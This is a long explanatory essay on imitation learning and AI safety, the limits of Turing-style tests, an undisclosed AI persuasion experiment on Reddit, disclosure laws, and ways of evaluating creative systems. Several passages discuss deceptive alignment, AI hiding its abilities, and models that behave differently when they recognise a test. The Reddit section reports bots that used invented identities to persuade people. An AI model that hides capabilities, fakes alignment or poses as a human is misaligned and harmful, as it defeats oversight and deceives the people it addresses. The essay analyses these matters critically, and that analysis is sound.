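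A designer could avoid some of this by limiting what the judge sees. If the judge sees only the finished blocks and not how long the robot took, the slow robot that fails 5% of the time is a perfect imitation, and the one that always fails is easy to spot. Even then, the ideal robot still fails 5% of the time. The designer also has to know in advance that, say, technique matters and speed doesn't, and Christiano doubts there is an easy and principled way around this problem.

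### Imitation by prediction

Language models learn to imitate people mainly through prediction. Training adjusts a model to give a higher probability to each next word in text that people wrote. This also minimizes a KL divergence, but of the human from the model rather than the model from the human. Prediction severely penalizes a model for leaving out things that people do. The machine that writes one kind of melody would have an infinite divergence, because people write nine other kinds that it never writes.

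Reversing the roles doesn't solve the problem. As long as the robot can never stack blocks quickly, its divergence is infinite whatever else it does. If it succeeded quickly 1% of the time and failed otherwise, the divergence would be about 4.18 nats. If it still succeeded quickly 1% of the time but failed only 5% of the time and succeeded slowly the other 94%, the divergence would be about 4.33 nats. Prediction therefore also favors failure, because any probability given to slow successes is wasted on something the person never does.

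Michael Cohen, an AI safety researcher, replied to Christiano in the forum discussion *Just Imitate Humans?*. He agrees that an imitator could fail in this way if it had too few examples or learned from them badly, but argues that a good predictor would learn to do as much of what the human does as it could. Cohen calls the complaint that one really wants the task done "just a wish for safe AGI", meaning a safe machine with general intelligence.

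This reply works better for text than for robots. A language model can type any sentence a person can type, so it has no equivalent of the robot's slow arm, but it can still lack the reasoning behind the sentence. A model that can't find a mathematician's short proof but could find a long one of its own is in the same position as the robot. As for the complaint about getting the task done, Cohen accepts that better methods than imitation would be preferable if someone could show they were safe.

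Another participant in the discussion objected that imitation is wasteful because a model that copies a person must learn many things unrelated to being useful or safe, such as "specific error tendencies and biases". A system trained to get results can ignore them. Cohen answered that an imitator has to model people only in the situations they will face, but conceded that human-level performance on some tasks is easier to reach than a model of a human. If so, developers who insist on imitation may fall behind those who don't.

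### The argument that imitation is safe

Cohen nevertheless sees safety as a great advantage of imitation. In *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, Cohen and Hutter (2025) argue that even a very advanced AI trained to imitate people would probably not cause human extinction.

Cohen and Hutter's main argument is that an AI which took control of humanity and then let it die out would be a terrible imitation of a human and easy to distinguish from one. No human has ever gained total control over humanity, and very few who did would let everyone die. An advanced imitator should be good at imitating, and its training pushes it toward "indistinguishability from humans", which they consider a fundamentally safe target. They argue that anyone who predicts a catastrophe has to explain in detail how such training could go so badly wrong.

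The claim about control is the weaker part of this argument. No one has ever ruled the world, but that may be because no one could, and some people might well have done so given the chance. *Just Imitate Humans?* proposes running a great many imitators at much faster than human speed, an advantage no group of humans has ever had. History is therefore weak evidence of what people, or good copies of them, would do with it.

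The claim about extinction is stronger, since almost everybody wants their family and friends to live. But it doesn't rule out a tyranny that leaves people alive, and "very few" does not mean nobody.

Most of Cohen and Hutter's paper is about six arguments that an imitator could still be dangerous. The one closest to the problem of passing tests is deceptive alignment, which they adapt from a 2019 paper by Evan Hubinger and colleagues. Suppose training produces a network containing a "subagent", a part with its own goal, and the subagent works out that training will alter it if the network imitates badly. It therefore makes sure the network imitates well until training ends, then pursues its own goal. During training, the network would behave as well as an honest imitator.

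Cohen and Hutter doubt that a subagent would come to believe what this plan requires: that it is part of a program on a computer on Earth, that its choices affect how training changes it, and that its later choices will affect the outside world. Training favors a subagent only for helping to predict what a person will do next. That task doesn't require a picture of a world that continues after the current calculation ends, and beliefs about the subagent's own future would add complexity without improving prediction.

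Cohen and Hutter also argue that the subagent could not protect itself. To imitate well, the network must contain another part that works out what a human would do. During training, the subagent just approves that part's answer every time. "A rock could do that", they write. Training should therefore replace the subagent with something simpler, or put its parameters to better use. The subagent cannot prevent this by behaving cleverly, because it can only approve the answer or spoil it.

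The same parameters might both imitate humans and decide whether to imitate them. Cohen and Hutter compare this case to a network that learned to recognize both pictures and music and was then trained only on pictures, so its ability to recognize music would fade.

The point about beliefs seems sound for a system that only predicts, but the point about self-protection is less secure. Training changes a parameter only to the extent that a small change would improve the predictions. If the subagent approves every answer so firmly that small changes to it make no difference, training would do little to alter it. A general pressure toward simpler networks would still weaken it, but perhaps slowly. Cohen and Hutter acknowledge that this part of their case is not a "knockdown argument" and that it depends on how engineers design the network.

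An imitator might also learn to plan better than the humans it imitates. David Krueger, whose argument Cohen and Hutter also discuss, suggested in *Just Imitate Humans?* that this could happen because superhuman planning is simpler to describe than human planning. Cohen replied that the training data would immediately rule out a powerful planner, because the people in the data don't try to take over the world. Krueger called this "a very good argument" but had in mind a neural network, not an ideal predictor. Such a network might suddenly learn to plan, and could be dangerous until it learned to plan with human limitations.

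### A test cannot see hidden ability

A human-like system and a more capable one that hides its abilities can behave identically in a test. Jones and Bergen's chatbots hid some of their knowledge because of their instructions, but a system with its own reasons to hide its abilities would look the same to a judge.

The forum post *turing test passing ai implies aligned ai* tried to avoid the difficulty but ended up illustrating it. The post assumes an AI copy of a particular person that no statistical test could distinguish from the original. One could then replace everyone in power with such a copy, one at a time, starting with the US president. If any replacement changed the likely outcomes, that change would distinguish the copy from the original, and the copy would fail the test. So a world run by the copies would be no worse than a world run by the people.

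One critic in the comments compared the Turing test to an honesty test for bank tellers. An applicant could pass the test, get the job and steal everything in reach. It would be odd to say then that the applicant must have failed the test, because a test takes place before the behavior matters. The bank's problem is worse if it also advertises the job to con artists who are excellent actors. A developer who trains a very powerful system and then tries to reduce it to human level is in a similar position, because a Turing test can't show whether the developer succeeded or the system "is hiding its strength".

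The post's author answered that the criterion is a mathematical property, not a procedure. The AI either would or would not behave like the person in every circumstance, whether or not anyone is watching. This position is consistent, and such a copy would be as safe as the original. But nobody can observe every circumstance, so the argument gives no way to know whether an AI meets the criterion.

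A system could score almost perfectly on a test of indistinguishability and still be dangerous. Suppose it behaves exactly like a person except in one situation in 100,000, where it does something disastrous. If situations come up in the test as often as they do in ordinary use, the total variation distance between the system's behavior and the person's is at most 0.00001. Even the best possible judge, seeing the response to a single situation, would then be right about whether it came from the system or the person at most 50.0005% of the time. In a test of 10,000 situations, there is about a 90% chance that the dangerous one never comes up.

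More testing would help against rare, random faults, but not against a system that recognizes tests and behaves differently in them. AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* reports that by 2026 some models could tell an evaluation from real use and change their behavior in response.

The post's author also replied that a developer could look for the smallest model that mimics the person, which would leave no room for exotic behavior. This resembles Cohen and Hutter's view that training should remove a useless subagent. The reply bases trust in a system on how developers made it, and the test itself adds little. The critic similarly concluded that the bank would do better to avoid attracting con artists in the first place.

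### Which systems the argument covers

Cohen and Hutter's argument covers systems trained only to imitate, not today's chatbots. After learning to predict text, chatbots go through reinforcement learning, which rewards good results and makes the rewarded behavior more likely. Cohen and Hutter explicitly exclude reinforcement learning systems that plan over the long term, because their training makes them "as competent as possible, not as human-like as possible". They want regulators to restrict advanced long-term planners and treat imitators more leniently.

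Imitation still plays a part in training a chatbot. Cohen, Hutter and colleagues (2025) write in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* that all the leading language models of the time learned from rewards with a penalty for straying too far from an earlier version that only predicted text. The penalty is the KL divergence of the new model from the predictor, the same measure that penalized the robot for stacking blocks slowly. If the predictor were a perfect copy of a trustworthy person, anything that person would never do would carry an infinite penalty that no reward could offset.

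A real predictor is never quite certain what people won't do. Suppose it leaves a one-in-a-million chance of some disastrous action that no trustworthy person would take. Predictive training barely discourages this, because the mistake costs it only about a millionth of a nat. But the penalty for taking the action every time is now

log(1,000,000) ≈ 13.8 nats

and no longer infinite, so a large enough reward can outweigh it. Cohen and colleagues prove a result of this kind for an idealized predictor and conclude that the penalty is not a reliable way to control an advanced system. A predictor that seems safe on its own can thus fail to make a reward-seeking system safe.

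Their remedy is a "pessimistic" imitator, which rules out an action unless it is confident that the person might take it. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* describes the change as a move from "Don't do anything [that you know] I would never do" to "Don't do anything I might never do". The stricter rule closes the loophole, but it can rule out every action, as when a robot may not stack blocks slowly because no human ever has. The system then has to ask a person for help.

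## Undisclosed AI on Reddit and the rules on disclosure

For four months in 2024 and 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich used AI accounts to argue with people on Reddit who did not know they were talking to machines. Interrogators in a Turing test know that one of their partners may be a machine and agree to take part, but the Reddit users had not agreed to take part, and their forum banned undisclosed AI. The EU, California and China now require, in some situations, that people be told they are dealing with an AI or with AI-made content. These rules do not clearly cover what happened on Reddit, and it is uncertain how much such disclosure protects people.

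### What the bots posted

On r/changemyview, a Reddit forum with almost four million users, people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. If a reply shifts their view, they award its author a "delta". The Zurich researchers, who never gave their names, describe their method in *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025). Their software picked out new posts that it could answer without recent knowledge and randomly assigned each one to one of three ways of writing a reply:

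- Generic: language models saw only the post.
- Personalized: another model first read up to 100 of the poster's earlier posts and comments and guessed the person's gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics.
- Community-aligned: the researchers trained a copy of GPT-4o on comments that had earned deltas in the past, so that it would write like a successful member of the forum.

For each post, the software generated 16 drafts, and a language model compared them in a knockout tournament. The winning draft was posted after a random delay of at least ten minutes. A researcher checked every comment for harmful content beforehand.

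The checks did not stop the bots from inventing personal histories. In *META*, the announcement that told users about the experiment, the CMV Mod Team (2025) listed comments in which bots posed as a rape victim, a trauma counselor, a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter and a patient who had received poor care in a foreign hospital. One bot wrote in the first person about being targeted by an older woman at 15.

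Jaidka and Ahmed (2026), in *How Far Did They Go?*, analyzed 1,532 of the comments after Reddit allowed the moderators to release them. Using a language model to classify the comments, they found that 43% claimed an identity in the first person, such as a profession, an ethnic group or a past experience. They reviewed 100 of these classifications and found no systematic errors. The category includes harmless-sounding remarks about a job, so most of these comments may not have involved trauma, but all the claims were false because a language model has no job or past.

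The bots appealed to personal experience in 65% of comments and to formal credentials in only 4%. This makes sense on an anonymous forum, where anyone can claim a degree but a detailed personal story is hard to challenge, especially one about abuse.

### How persuasive they were

The researchers reported how often each kind of reply earned a delta:

| Replies | Share that earned a delta | 95% confidence interval |
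|---|---|---|
| Personalized | 18% | 13% to 25% |
| Generic | 17% | 12% to 23% |
| Community-aligned | 9% | 5% to 14% |
| Human users | 3% | 2% to 3% |

The comparison with human users favors the bots. The human figure covers every direct reply to a post, including ones written in a few seconds, while each bot comment was chosen as the best of 16 drafts. The researchers also made a fairer comparison with experienced users who had earned at least 30 deltas. The personalized replies did better than 98% of these users, and the generic replies better than 96%.

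A more serious problem is that the figures cover only 478 of the 1,061 posts the bots answered. The researchers discarded the rest because the posts had since disappeared from the forum. People who regretted a post may have been more likely to delete it, and nobody knows how they would have responded to the bots. If none of the deleted posts had led to a delta, and the three groups were about equal in size, the bots' overall success rate would have been

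(0.146 × 478) / 1,061 ≈ 6.6%,

where 0.146 is the average of the three rates. That is still more than twice the human rate. The Decoder gives totals of 137 deltas for 1,783 comments, which works out at a similar 7.7%. Pursuit's *We can't tell if we're being persuaded by a person* also criticizes the researchers for not controlling for other bots and trolls. Some of the people who awarded deltas may not have been people.

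Profiling users, which was among the most objectionable parts of the experiment, made no measurable difference to how persuasive the bots were. The bots trained to write like members of the community were the least persuasive, earning deltas about half as often as the generic ones. With groups of about 160 posts, that difference is only just statistically significant, and the training may have made the replies worse in other ways. Still, the result does not support the idea that a machine persuades people better by blending in.

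Other research also suggests that the bots did not need to pose as people. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, compared AI with professional canvassers and champion debaters in 18,978 conversations. The AI was reliably more persuasive, mainly because it could produce more information quickly. After coaching, the experts could match an AI that had to write at human speed and length. The Zurich researchers did not report whether comments with invented identities earned more deltas than those without, so it is unknown whether the lies contributed to their results.

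### Whether anyone noticed

The researchers wrote that users "never raised concerns" that AI had written the comments and took this as confirmation that people find AI text hard to recognize. This is weak evidence, because nobody asked the users to judge who had written anything, and the forum's rules may have kept anyone who suspected a bot in March from saying so publicly. When the moderators announced the experiment, they had to explain that Rule 3 did not forbid people to discuss the fake accounts.

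By then, Reddit had already removed some of the accounts for breaking its terms of service, according to the CMV Mod Team, which listed 13 that were still active. Jaidka and Ahmed count 33 accounts in the released comments, so Reddit had apparently removed more than half. Whether a disguise worked depended on who or what was checking, as in the tests by Hager and colleagues, where detection software did better than people.

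### The dispute over the experiment

The researchers told the moderators about the experiment in March 2025, after it had ended. They apologized for breaking the forum's rules but argued that the subject was too important to leave unstudied and that disclosure would have made the study impossible. They pointed out that in most persuasion experiments, paid participants know that someone is observing them.

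The moderators replied that OpenAI had tested its models' persuasiveness on a downloaded copy of the forum, without experimenting on anyone. That method avoids the ethical problem, but it can't show whether a real person changes their mind, which was a legitimate question for the Zurich researchers to ask.

However, the researchers had more honest ways to study it. One reader of Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025) borrowed the philosopher Sissela Bok's idea that when a plan has to stay secret, people can still consent to that type of secret. The researchers could have asked the forum whether it would accept some study involving hidden bots, without saying when it would happen. The reader suspected that most members would have refused. A refusal would have been a reason not to run the study, and the risk of one did not justify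 failing to ask.

According to 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*, the university's ethics committee had called the project "exceptionally challenging" in advance and advised the researchers to justify their approach better, inform participants as much as possible and follow the platform's rules. This advice was not binding. The moderators say the researchers later switched from arguments based on values to personalized ones without consulting the committee again. In the prompt for profiling users, the researchers falsely told the model that the users had "provided informed consent" and told it not to worry about privacy.

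After the moderators complained, the university gave the lead researcher a formal warning but declined to oppose publication, saying the project had produced important insights at minimal risk. In Horizons' *The Reddit moderators rightfully think of themselves as protectors* (2025), the bioethicist Samia Hurst, a member of Switzerland's national ethics commission, says that study participants must learn about the risks even when these are low. By that standard, minimal risk did not justify not informing users.

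Reddit's chief lawyer, Ben Lee, called the experiment "deeply wrong on both a moral and legal level". The company banned the accounts and prepared legal demands. Swissinfo reported that data protection commissioner Dominika Blonski was concerned the profiling might have been illegal. The researchers then decided not to publish, and the university promised to review such projects more strictly and consult online communities beforehand.

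Critics worried about the forum as much as about individual users. In comments quoted by Retraction Watch, Sara Gilbert, research director of Cornell University's Citizens and Technology Lab, asked whether people would still trust that they weren't talking to bots, and whether the forum could do its job if they didn't. The harm to trust extends beyond the bots' comments, because a user who reads a moving story on the forum now has to wonder whether a bot wrote it, even if a person did. In *A Case For Ethical and Transparent Research Experiments in the Public Interest*, Gilbert and her colleagues Zimmer and Matias call the experiment unethical but defend experiments of this general kind when researchers run them openly.

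### When human-likeness is deception

A false claim to be human is the clearest case of deception. A researcher approved each comment before it appeared, including those in which the AI posed as a rape victim and as a Black man, and must have known that readers would believe something untrue.

Silence about being an AI is harder to judge, because whether it deceives people depends on what they have reason to expect. One of the bots' comments defended the chicken sold at Costco, and its opening contained no claim about who wrote it. The comment still misled readers, because an ordinary username on a forum that bans undisclosed AI implies that a person is writing. In a video game, by contrast, a shopkeeper who never mentions being software misleads hardly anyone.

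A machine can also behave like a person when everyone knows it is a machine. The companion app Replika tells its users that it loves and misses them. They know it is an app, but they may still come to believe, falsely, that it has these feelings.

*Towards A Framework for Levels of Anthropomorphic Deception in Robots and AI* (Babel, Saunderson and Rismani, 2026) addresses this last problem with a four-level scale. A system's level depends on whether it presents itself as human-like, as having agency (goals of its own) and as having selfhood (feelings and a lasting identity).

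| Level | How the system presents itself | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | As a machine, with no human-like features | A silent robot vacuum cleaner |
| 1 | Human-like, but it reminds users that it is a machine | An assistant that says "I am just a robot" |
| 2 | Human-like and with its own goals, without correcting users | A fitness coach that says "I believe in you!" |
| 3 | As having feelings, desires or a lasting self | A companion that says it will miss the user |

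Babel and colleagues think Level 1 should be the norm. They think Level 2 needs a strong reason, such as helping children learn, and Level 3 is acceptable only in rare emergencies, such as when it might prevent a suicide. At every level, they want informed consent obtained through a conversation about the system's methods and risks rather than a clause in a user agreement.

The scale is useful to designers because they can apply it to particular sentences. A robot vacuum cleaner that says "I love to vacuum!" jumps from Level 0 to Level 3, and it can return to Level 1 by adding that robots can't really love things. But the scale measures how a machine talks about itself, not whether people know it is a machine. The comment about Costco's chicken claims no feelings or lasting identity, so it would rank below a Replika message, although its readers made the more basic mistake of thinking a person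 wrote it. A rule for online discussions therefore has to address whether the writer is a machine separately from how the machine talks about itself.

Babel and colleagues also use the word "deception" inconsistently, defining it as a deliberate act but counting human-like design as deceptive whether or not the designer intended to mislead anyone. According to Ferrario, Vinay and colleagues (2026), in *A Scoping Review of the Ethical Perspectives*, the philosopher Marchegiani avoids this difficulty by arguing that human-like chatbots do not always deceive if deception requires an intention to mislead, and that the main problem is the false beliefs people form about them. These beliefs can lead people to apply the wrong social rules to a chatbot, for example by feeling obliged to it, and so undermine their control over their own choices.

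Suppose a developer gives a chatbot a cheerful manner to make it more pleasant to use, and a lonely user concludes that it cares about them. The developer hasn't tried to deceive anyone, but the user is as mistaken as if the developer had. Intention matters when we decide whom to blame, but Marchegiani's approach is better for deciding what to fix. It also explains why fiction is usually harmless, since someone who enjoys a chatbot's affection while knowing it isn't real has no false belief to correct.

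### From the red flag to the counterfeit person

Calls for machines to identify themselves are older than today's chatbots. In *Turing's Red Flag* (2016), the Australian AI researcher Toby Walsh proposed that designers should make an autonomous system unlikely to be mistaken for anything else, and that the system "should identify itself at the start of any interaction with another agent." He modeled the proposal on an 1865 British law that required a person with a red flag to walk in front of motor vehicles.

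Walsh's proposal requires that a machine be designed so that people can recognize it as one at any moment, and that it announce what it is at the start of an interaction. The robotic voices that Schneier and Raghavan proposed would meet the first requirement. A chatbot that introduces itself as an AI and then talks exactly like a person meets only the second.

The philosopher Daniel Dennett wanted something closer to a ban. His 2023 Atlantic essay, *The Problem With Counterfeit People*, compared AI systems that pass as human to counterfeit money and argued that the law should punish anyone who makes them or passes them on. A forged banknote harms more than the person who accepts it, because people who can't trust banknotes stop accepting real ones. Gilbert's worry about r/changemyview follows the same reasoning.

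Disclosure would satisfy Dennett because, by the same analogy, a banknote with "copy" printed across it is not a forgery. He hoped that technology could supply an equivalent, much as scanners and copiers detect a pattern hidden in real banknotes and block copying. But text has no physical material to carry such a pattern, and anyone can retype it.

### The law in December 2026

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act requires companies that provide AI systems meant to interact directly with people to design them so that people learn they are dealing with an AI, at the latest when the interaction begins. The requirement doesn't apply if a reasonably well-informed and observant person would find it obvious that they are dealing with an AI, or if the law authorizes the system for detecting and investigating crime.

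The article also requires providers of AI generators to mark their output so that software can recognize it as AI-made, except where the AI only helps with routine editing. Anyone who publishes a deepfake must disclose that it is artificial, though they can do so in a way that doesn't spoil an obviously artistic or satirical work. AI-written text that informs the public about matters of public interest also needs a label, unless a person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility.

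The duty to tell people that they are dealing with an AI has applied since August 2, 2026. A deal that EU negotiators reached in May 2026 gave generators already on the market until December 2, 2026 to start marking their output, so there has been almost no time to see how well the marking works.

Article 50 would probably not have stopped the Zurich experiment. It did not yet apply, and its main duty falls on companies that provide AI systems, not on everyone who pastes a system's output into a forum. The researchers might also have used the exception for reviewed text, since one of them read every comment before it appeared.

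California's older law would not have helped much either. Since 2019 it has banned using a bot to mislead people about its artificial identity in order to sell them something or influence their vote. The Zurich researchers were not selling anything or campaigning.

A newer California law on companion chatbots, in force since January 2026, takes an approach closer to Marchegiani's. It requires a clear notice whenever a reasonable person would otherwise think the chatbot was human, whatever the company intended. If the company knows a user is a minor, the chatbot must also remind them at least every three hours that it is not human and suggest a break.

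China has rules specifically for AI services that imitate a human personality and engage users emotionally. Its internet regulator published a draft in December 2025, and the final version took effect in July 2026. The draft required companies to tell users they were talking to an AI, to remind them again if they seemed to be growing dependent, and to suggest a break after two hours of continuous use. It also barred companies from designing these services to replace users' social lives.

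Ferrario and colleagues reviewed 22 ethical studies of human-like chatbots and found that many recommended disclosure but none specified how it should work over time. California and China address this gap with reminders at intervals of three hours and two hours, respectively, but there is little evidence that either interval is long or short enough.

Babel and colleagues suggest that Level 3 systems may already be illegal in the EU. Article 50 seems an unlikely basis, because a companion app can meet its requirements by labeling itself an AI and still claim to be in love. Article 5 is more relevant because it bans manipulative techniques, but it applies only when they distort people's behavior in a way that causes or is likely to cause significant harm, and a single "I miss you" message is unlikely to meet that standard.

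### Does disclosure protect people?

Disclosure tells people that they are talking to a machine, which many people want to know for its own sake. It is less certain whether disclosure also makes them harder to influence.

Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested whether a chatbot can persuade people who know they are using a chatbot but don't know its purpose. For eight weeks, some of the 3,160 participants used a chatbot that covertly argued against their view of an economic policy whenever the subject came up. This shifted their attitudes by only 0.034 standard deviations, or about 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no question. A single conversation in which the chatbot argued openly shifted other participants' attitudes by 0.36 standard deviations, or about 21 points.

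So a machine can be very persuasive even when people know that it is a machine and that it is trying to persuade them. This fits the Reddit results, because the bots there hid that they were machines but argued openly, as people on r/changemyview ask others to do. Kalla concludes that experiments like the open-conversation one probably exaggerate the danger to democracy, since chatbots can't force people into political arguments. That is reassuring about ordinary chatbot use but less so about forums and comment sections, where the people who control the bots can start the argument.

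In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025), Gallegos and colleagues showed Americans AI-written messages about public policies, labeled as written by either an AI or a human expert. Most participants believed the labels, but the messages were about equally persuasive either way. Participants may reasonably have judged the argument rather than its source. A label might matter more for the Reddit comments that relied on a personal story, since "I was a victim" is not evidence if a machine wrote it.

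Jaidka and Ahmed conclude from the Reddit comments that rules on disclosure are not enough and that independent auditors should examine how AI systems make themselves seem credible. This may be right, but they can't show it from their data, because they studied only undisclosed AI comments and had no labeled ones to compare them with.

Disclosure also does little to change how people feel about a chatbot. Babel and colleagues note Marchegiani's point that people can apply the wrong social rules to a chatbot even when they know what it is. What the chatbot says during a conversation can weaken the effect of a notice at the start. Changing how it talks may prevent false beliefs about its inner life better than a label does.

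### Less human-like language

*HumT DumT* (Cheng, Yu and Jurafsky, 2025) examined collections of chatbot answers that people had compared and found that users preferred the less human-like answer in many contexts, contrary to what developers might assume. The paper measures how human-like a text sounds by how much more probable it is, according to a language model, after words like "he said" or "she said" than after "it said". Cheng, Yu and Jurafsky also used this measure to train a model to sound less human without making it perform worse.

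This suggests that making chatbots more machine-like need not make them less useful. But the comparisons were mostly between single answers, so they provide little evidence about companion apps, whose users may want a human-like manner above all. Ferrario and colleagues also describe a 2025 meta-analysis by Stefanie Klein, in which human-like cues in text chatbots had a small positive effect on people's attitudes, trust and behavior. The two results are compatible, since people may feel slightly warmer toward a human-like chatbot and still prefer the plainer answer when they want information.

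Some doubts about less human-like machines concern tasks where a relationship helps. Babel and colleagues cite research questioning whether a robot can be an effective tutor or companion if it keeps reminding people that it has no goals of its own. They would allow Level 2 in such cases. The case for this exception depends on whether the benefit requires the false belief. A fitness coach might work just as well with "You've improved every week" as with "I believe in you!", and researchers could easily compare the two.

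### Suleyman's case against AI that seems to be a person

In August 2025 Mustafa Suleyman, who then ran Microsoft's AI division, took the objection further. His essay *We must build AI for people; not to be a person* warns of "seemingly conscious AI", meaning AI that convinces people it has experiences, whether or not it does. Suleyman saw no evidence that existing systems were conscious, but he thought developers could soon build one that seemed conscious by combining fluent language with a long memory, an empathetic personality, apparent goals and claims about its own feelings.

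Suleyman mainly worried that some people who believed an AI was conscious would become attached to it, and that others would campaign for its rights or even its citizenship, which would distract from the needs of people and animals. A system would seem conscious only if developers gave it the features that create that impression, so they could also leave them out. Suleyman wanted AI that always presents itself as an AI and doesn't claim to suffer or to have desires of its own. In the terms Babel and colleagues use, this would rule out Level 3.

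The argument is strongest for features that a developer adds to keep people using a product. For example, an app can answer a question without telling its user that it missed them. Alon, Barnby and colleagues (2026), in *ToM4AI 2026*, reach a similar view from the study of how people and machines understand other minds. They suggest, as a closing thought rather than a finding, that "human-like social intelligence should not be the ultimate engineering goal for AI", partly because giving up that goal could make people less inclined to see machines as human.

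Suleyman's position is weak because a machine's denials are only as reliable as its developer's knowledge. If an AI system did have experiences, training it never to mention them would lead people to believe, falsely, that it had none. Babel and colleagues face the same difficulty, since they say they take no position on whether AI could be sentient, yet call a machine's claim to selfhood "an explicit lie". A more careful rule would have the machine say what its developers know: that it is an AI, that it learned to talk about feelings from human writing, and that such talk is therefore poor evidence that it has feelings.

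### The cost of honest labels

Disclosing the use of AI can put the person or company that does it at a disadvantage. In several of the experiments on music and poetry, people rated the same work lower when they believed a machine had made it. Disclosure can also reduce sales. In *Machines vs. Humans* (2019), Luo and colleagues studied sales calls to more than 6,000 customers of a financial company. Chatbots that did not identify themselves sold as much as skilled employees, but disclosing the chatbot at the start of the call cut purchases by almost 80%. Customers who were told hung up sooner and thought the chatbot knew less. The system was older, and people may mind less now that chatbots are familiar, but the result shows why a company would rather not disclose if its competitors don't. A law that requires all of them to disclose removes the disadvantage of being the only one to do so.

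*Truth Sleuth and Trend Bender* (2025) describes a small experiment on YouTube that, unlike the Zurich one, disclosed its use of AI. An account whose profile identified it as an AI checked the claims in videos and posted comments that challenged them. Some users debated with it, while one replied "CHATGPT" with laughing emojis and left. The experimenters thought the disclosure had put off other users too. YouTube removed many of the early comments, more likely because they contained links than because they were labelled as a bot's. More comments stayed up once the account left out links and posted less often. But if platforms did treat such labels as a sign of spam, bot operators would have a reason to leave them out.

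Labels are also easy to lose. A screenshot or a copied paragraph can omit the original notice, and converting a file can remove the hidden information that identifies it as AI-made. People who do see labels may stop noticing them, as they do with cookie notices.

Someone who wants to deceive people can leave the label off. R/changemyview already had a rule against undisclosed AI, and the Zurich researchers knowingly broke it. A disclosure rule works against such people only if somebody can catch them. Reddit told Research Live that it had improved its automated detection after the experiment (*Researchers used Reddit to conduct undisclosed AI-based study*). Better detection would help, but every false alarm would mean accusing a real person of being a machine, on a forum where people tell painful stories about themselves.

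## Other ways to evaluate creative and working systems

Labeling a song as machine-made doesn't show whether the song is good or whether the machine is getting better at writing them. Developers who give up indistinguishability as a goal still need a way to measure progress. Researchers in computational creativity, the study of programs that make art, music or ideas, have proposed several measures over the past 25 years, and economists have more recently proposed one for AI that does ordinary work. Few of these measures have been used much, and a determined developer could game any of them.

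### Surprising the programmer

In 2001 Selmer Bringsjord and two colleagues proposed the Lovelace test, named after Ada Lovelace, who wrote in the 1840s that Charles Babbage's planned computer could not originate anything. As Loughran and O'Neill describe it, a program passes if it produces something and its designer cannot explain how. The conversational tricks that win Turing tests don't help, because the designer is the hardest person for a program to fool.

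To pass, a program must produce output that its programmer can't explain, so unpredictable output isn't enough. A program that composes by mutating melodies at random and keeping the best ones will surprise its programmer, who can still explain any result by pointing to the rules for mutation and selection. Loughran and O'Neill suspect that no program can pass, because someone who understands the code can always offer some explanation. They also consider the standard unfair, because critics trace a human artist's style to teachers and influences without concluding that the artist isn't creative.

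Language models also make it unclear how detailed an explanation has to be. A developer can explain in general how training on text produces a model that writes sonnets, but usually can't explain why a particular sonnet contains a particular word. No language model can pass if the general explanation is enough, but if more detail is required, almost everything a model writes passes, regardless of quality. Developers could also improve a program's chances of passing by understanding it less.

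Mark Riedl's Lovelace 2.0 test (2014) drops the requirement that nobody can explain the result. A human evaluator asks for a type of work that meets certain conditions, such as a story in which aliens abduct a boy and a girl saves the world with the help of a talking cat. A referee rules out requests that would be unrealistic for an average person. Each time the result satisfies the evaluator, the program passes the round and gets a harder request, until it fails. Its score is the average number of rounds it passes across evaluators, so a program that passes 4, 6 and 8 rounds with three evaluators scores 6.

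The evaluator knows that a machine is doing the work, so the program gains nothing by appearing human. The test also includes the interaction that listening tests lack. However, it mostly measures how well a program follows instructions. If the evaluator asks for a story with a talking cat, a dull one can pass. The score also depends on how quickly the evaluators raise the difficulty, so two programs' scores are comparable only if the same evaluators test both. A developer could game the test by training a program on long lists of conditions.

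### Counting creative acts

Pease and Colton objected that Turing-style tests encourage pastiche, and proposed two models instead. FACE describes what a creative program does, and IDEA describes the effect on an audience.

FACE stands for framing information, aesthetic measures, concepts and expressions of concepts. A program can produce an item of each kind or invent a method for producing such items, so there are eight kinds of creative act. Pease and Colton illustrate them with the comics of Gustave Verbeek, whose panels continue the story when the reader turns them upside down. The concept is a picture that makes sense both ways up, and the expression is a particular drawing. The aesthetic is the idea that art can mean different things from different angles, and the framing information is an account of why the artist worked this way. Discovering that birds in the sky can double as waves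 in the sea provides a method for making more such drawings.

Researchers can count a program's creative acts or the kinds of acts it performs, or they can judge the quality of the results. The number of acts is easy to inflate because a single brushstroke or musical note counts as one. The number of kinds is slightly harder to inflate, but a developer could still add one by attaching a stock paragraph to every picture and calling it framing information. Lamb, Brown and Clarke (2018), in *Evaluating Computational Creativity*, consider all of these scoring methods vague. They also report that the FACE model ranked a set of music improvisation programs in the opposite order from other methods.

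### Measuring the effect on an audience

In the IDEA model, each member of an audience reports how a work changed their well-being, from −1 (much worse) to +1 (much better), and how much effort they spent trying to appreciate it, from 0 to 1. If *n* people report changes *w*, with an average of *m*, then

popularity = sum of (1 + w) / 2n

divisiveness = sum of |w − m| / n

indifference = 1 − (sum of |w| / n).

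Suppose a strange new piece delights two of its four listeners (a change of +1 each) and appalls the other two (−1 each), while a pleasant pastiche produces a change of +0.2 in every listener.

| | Strange piece | Pastiche |
|---|---|---|
| Popularity | (2 + 2 + 0 + 0) / 8 = 0.5 | (4 × 1.2) / 8 = 0.6 |
| Divisiveness | 4 / 4 = 1 | 0 / 4 = 0 |
| Indifference | 1 − 4/4 = 0 | 1 − 0.8/4 = 0.8 |

A test of origin could not show this difference, because it records only whether listeners think a person or a machine wrote the piece. If listeners could only guess in both cases, the two pieces would get the same score. If they attributed the strange piece to a machine because it was strange, the pastiche would win. The pastiche also wins on popularity, so asking listeners whether they liked each piece would not have shown the difference either. Only the other two numbers show that the strange piece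 mattered to its listeners and the pastiche hardly did.

Pease and Colton combine these numbers with the average effort, which they call provocation. An "acquired taste" is popular and takes effort:

acquired taste = (popularity + provocation) / 2

instant appeal = (1 + popularity − provocation) / 2.

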